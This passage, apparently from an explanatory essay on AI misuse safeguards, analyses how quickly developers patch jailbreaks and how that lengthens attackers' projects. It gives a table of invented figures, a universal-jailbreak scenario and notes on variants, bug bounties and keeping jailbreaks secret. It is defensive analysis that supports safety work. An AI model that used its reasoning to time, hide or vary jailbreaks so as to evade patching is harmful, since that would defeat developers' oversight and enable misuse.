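Suppose an attacker's project needs answers to 60 requests, and the attacker can use only three answers a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. Each jailbreak takes 30 hours to find, or 3.75 eight-hour working days, and the developer repairs it a fixed number of days after the attacker starts using it.

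| Invented figures | Jailbreaks needed | Days spent finding them | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair takes 20 days | 1 | 3.75 | About 24 |
| Repair takes 5 days | 4 | 15 | 35 |
| Repair takes 1 day | 20 | 75 | 95 |

Cutting the repair time from 20 days to one lengthens the attack from 24 days to 95. If half of would-be attackers would keep going for 24 days but only one in twenty for 95, the faster repair reduces the number who finish by a factor of ten. Finding a jailbreak takes 30 hours in both cases, so a developer can reduce the risk without making new jailbreaks harder to find.

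Collected attacks then serve to fix each weakness before anyone can exploit it for long, even if training on them doesn't prevent the next one. In the example safety case, the developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data and updates the model and its filters every 24 hours. Peng and colleagues' filter, which learned from one example of each strategy, suggests that such quick repairs are technically possible. OpenAI fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from US government testers, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). An attack that used the flaws had worked about half the time.

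Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak made all the safeguards useless. Risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. A developer that responded within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the model, would keep the risk below the limit. The three-month figure depends on their example values, and they describe the whole calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

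Fast repair helps only if the developer learns about the jailbreak. Someone who finds one and keeps it secret may be able to use it for months. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore monitors outputs, pays for reports, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice.

The patch also has to cover close variants of the jailbreak. If changing a few words makes it work again, the attacker may need minutes instead of another 30 hours. A developer can test this by making several variants of a jailbreak, giving each to a different tester and measuring how long the testers keep getting answers as the developer releases patches. Clymer and colleagues add that the developer shouldn't train on the testers' attacks outside its normal patching process. Otherwise the safeguards could overfit to the testers' methods and seem stronger than they are.

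The calculation also assumes that attackers gain nothing by making more requests per day. If they could get all 60 answers on the first day and use them later, a repair the next morning would come too late. It would also come too late if one or two answers were enough to cause serious harm, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. And a developer that has released a model's weights can't repair the copies other people have downloaded.
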